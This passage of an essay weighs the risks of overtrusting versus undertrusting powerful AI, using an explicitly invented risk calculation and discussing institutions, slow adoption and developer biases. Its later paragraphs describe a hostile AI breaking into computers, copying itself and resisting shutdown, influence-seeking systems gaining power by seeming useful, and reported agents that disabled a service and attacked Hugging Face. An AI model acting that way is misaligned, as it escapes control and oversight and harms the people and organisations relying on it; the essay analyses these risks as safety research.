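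In March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that inspectors in Iraq had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and their own searches found no such programme. Historians disagree about how far a real belief in Iraqi weapons caused the war, but the inspectors' correct report didn't prevent it.

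People could also ignore sound warnings about AI. In Bostrom's story, critics have wrongly predicted disaster so often that nobody listens when they are right. The dangerous system's good record therefore leads people both to trust it too much and to take its critics less seriously than they should.

People might also reject AI systems that could protect them. Christiano argues that if AI systems become more sophisticated than people, any defence against dangerous AI systems will have to be automated. A government that refused to use such a defence would have to depend on people to spot behaviour they couldn't understand. But the defensive system could be untrustworthy too, so refusing it isn't always a mistake. There is no evidence yet on how often people would face this choice.

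### Weighing one error against the other

Suppose a society has to decide whether to rely on a powerful new AI system that could also help protect it from other dangers. The following numbers are invented and serve only to illustrate the reasoning. There is a 10% chance that the system is untrustworthy. If it is, there is a 50% chance that people trust it anyway, and then a 20% chance that it does damage beyond recovery. The risk from overtrust is

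0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1%

There is a 90% chance that the system is trustworthy. If it is, there is a 30% chance that people refuse it, and then a 1% chance of a catastrophe that it would have prevented. The risk from undertrust is

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.27%

People can become more suspicious of every system, or they can get better at telling which systems deserve trust. In the table below, general suspicion makes people 25 percentage points less likely to trust a system, whether or not it deserves trust. Better judgment halves both the rate at which people trust systems that don't deserve it and the rate at which they distrust systems that do.

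| | Trust an untrustworthy system | Refuse a trustworthy one | Risk from overtrust | Risk from undertrust | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 30% | 1% | 0.27% | 1.27% |
| General suspicion | 25% | 55% | 0.5% | 0.495% | 0.995% |
| Better discrimination | 25% | 15% | 0.5% | 0.135% | 0.635% |

If people become more suspicious of all technologies, the risk from overtrust halves but the risk from undertrust nearly doubles, so the total risk falls by only about a fifth. The total halves if they instead get better at judging which technologies to trust. This matters because many of the remedies tested in experiments, such as most explanations of AI advice, raise trust in good and bad advice alike.

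Extra suspicion reduces the total risk here only because of the numbers invented for the example. Each percentage point of extra suspicion removes 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 points of risk from overtrust and adds 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 points from undertrust. If the chance that the system is untrustworthy were below about 4.8% instead of 10%, extra suspicion would do more harm than good. Nobody knows any of these probabilities well enough to tell whether extra suspicion would raise or lower the risk in the real world.

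The calculation also leaves out the system's ordinary benefits and treats trust as all or nothing, though people can use a system while limiting what it can do. If such limits cut the chance of irreversible damage from 20% to 10%, the risk from overtrust would halve even if people's judgment didn't improve. Any effective safeguard that makes mistakes easier to reverse would also reduce this risk.

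### Whether trust is the real problem

Many social scientists would look for the causes of a catastrophe in institutions and incentives before individual psychology. When competitors are racing each other, even people with perfect judgement can make dangerous choices. Good judgement also helps little if the people who have it, like NASA's engineers, don't have the final say.

The Global Priorities Institute's *Psychology and Behavioral Science Research Agenda* (2024) argues that many pivotal moments will still depend on human decisions, such as whether to build a dangerous technology or use nuclear weapons. That is a reason to study those decisions, but it doesn't show that judgement matters more than institutions. The argument is most persuasive when a few people have to decide quickly. Petrov worked within strict rules, but he still had to judge whether his computer's missile warning was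 real. Judgement probably matters less when millions of people and companies gradually hand over decisions to technology because their competitors do.

Another objection is that society will have time to correct its mistakes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the economy over decades, because people and organisations adapt slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Richards and colleagues make a similar case about extinction. AI systems depend on people for chips, power stations and raw materials, and a fully automated economy would take a long time to build. In their view, people could intervene at each major step towards it.

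Slow adoption would help a great deal if problems showed up early, but less if a system behaved well at every checkpoint, since each one would give people another reason to trust it. It would not refute Kulveit and colleagues, who describe a gradual loss of control. Warnings also help only if people act on them, and OpenAI resumed testing after its agents had knocked out an internal service. Adoption hasn't been uniformly slow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the number of people who use general-purpose AI at almost a billion, about three years after ChatGPT's release. However, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for uses like running a power grid, which is very different from giving advice as a chatbot.

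A sufficiently capable hostile system might not need anyone's trust, because it could break into computers, copy itself and resist being shut down. The attack on Hugging Face partly supports this, since nobody there had chosen to trust OpenAI's agents. But OpenAI had trusted the barriers around them and given them computing power. A system has to become powerful before it can do without trust, and Christiano expects influence-seeking systems to gain their early power by being useful. If a system became that powerful inside a laboratory, before anyone else used it, only its developers' trust would matter.

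The AI researcher Andrew Critch has argued that developers are prone to several well-established biases. People tend to overestimate their control over events and to believe that misfortunes are less likely to happen to them than to others. Software teams often stick with failing projects. People also come to like things simply by seeing them often, as Robert Bornstein found in 1989 when he combined the results of 208 experiments. A developer who has worked with a system every day for a year might therefore trust it more than the evidence warrants.

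If Critch is right, misplaced trust still matters, but developers' trust matters more than the public's. In the illustrative calculation, the 50% chance that people trust an untrustworthy system would then mostly reflect how well a few hundred people at AI companies judge their own work. They know far more about their systems than the public does, which should make them better judges. But NASA's managers had the same advantage with the Shuttle and still greatly underestimated its risk. Most of the studies behind Critch's list tested people who don't build AI, so they can't show how biased AI developers are.
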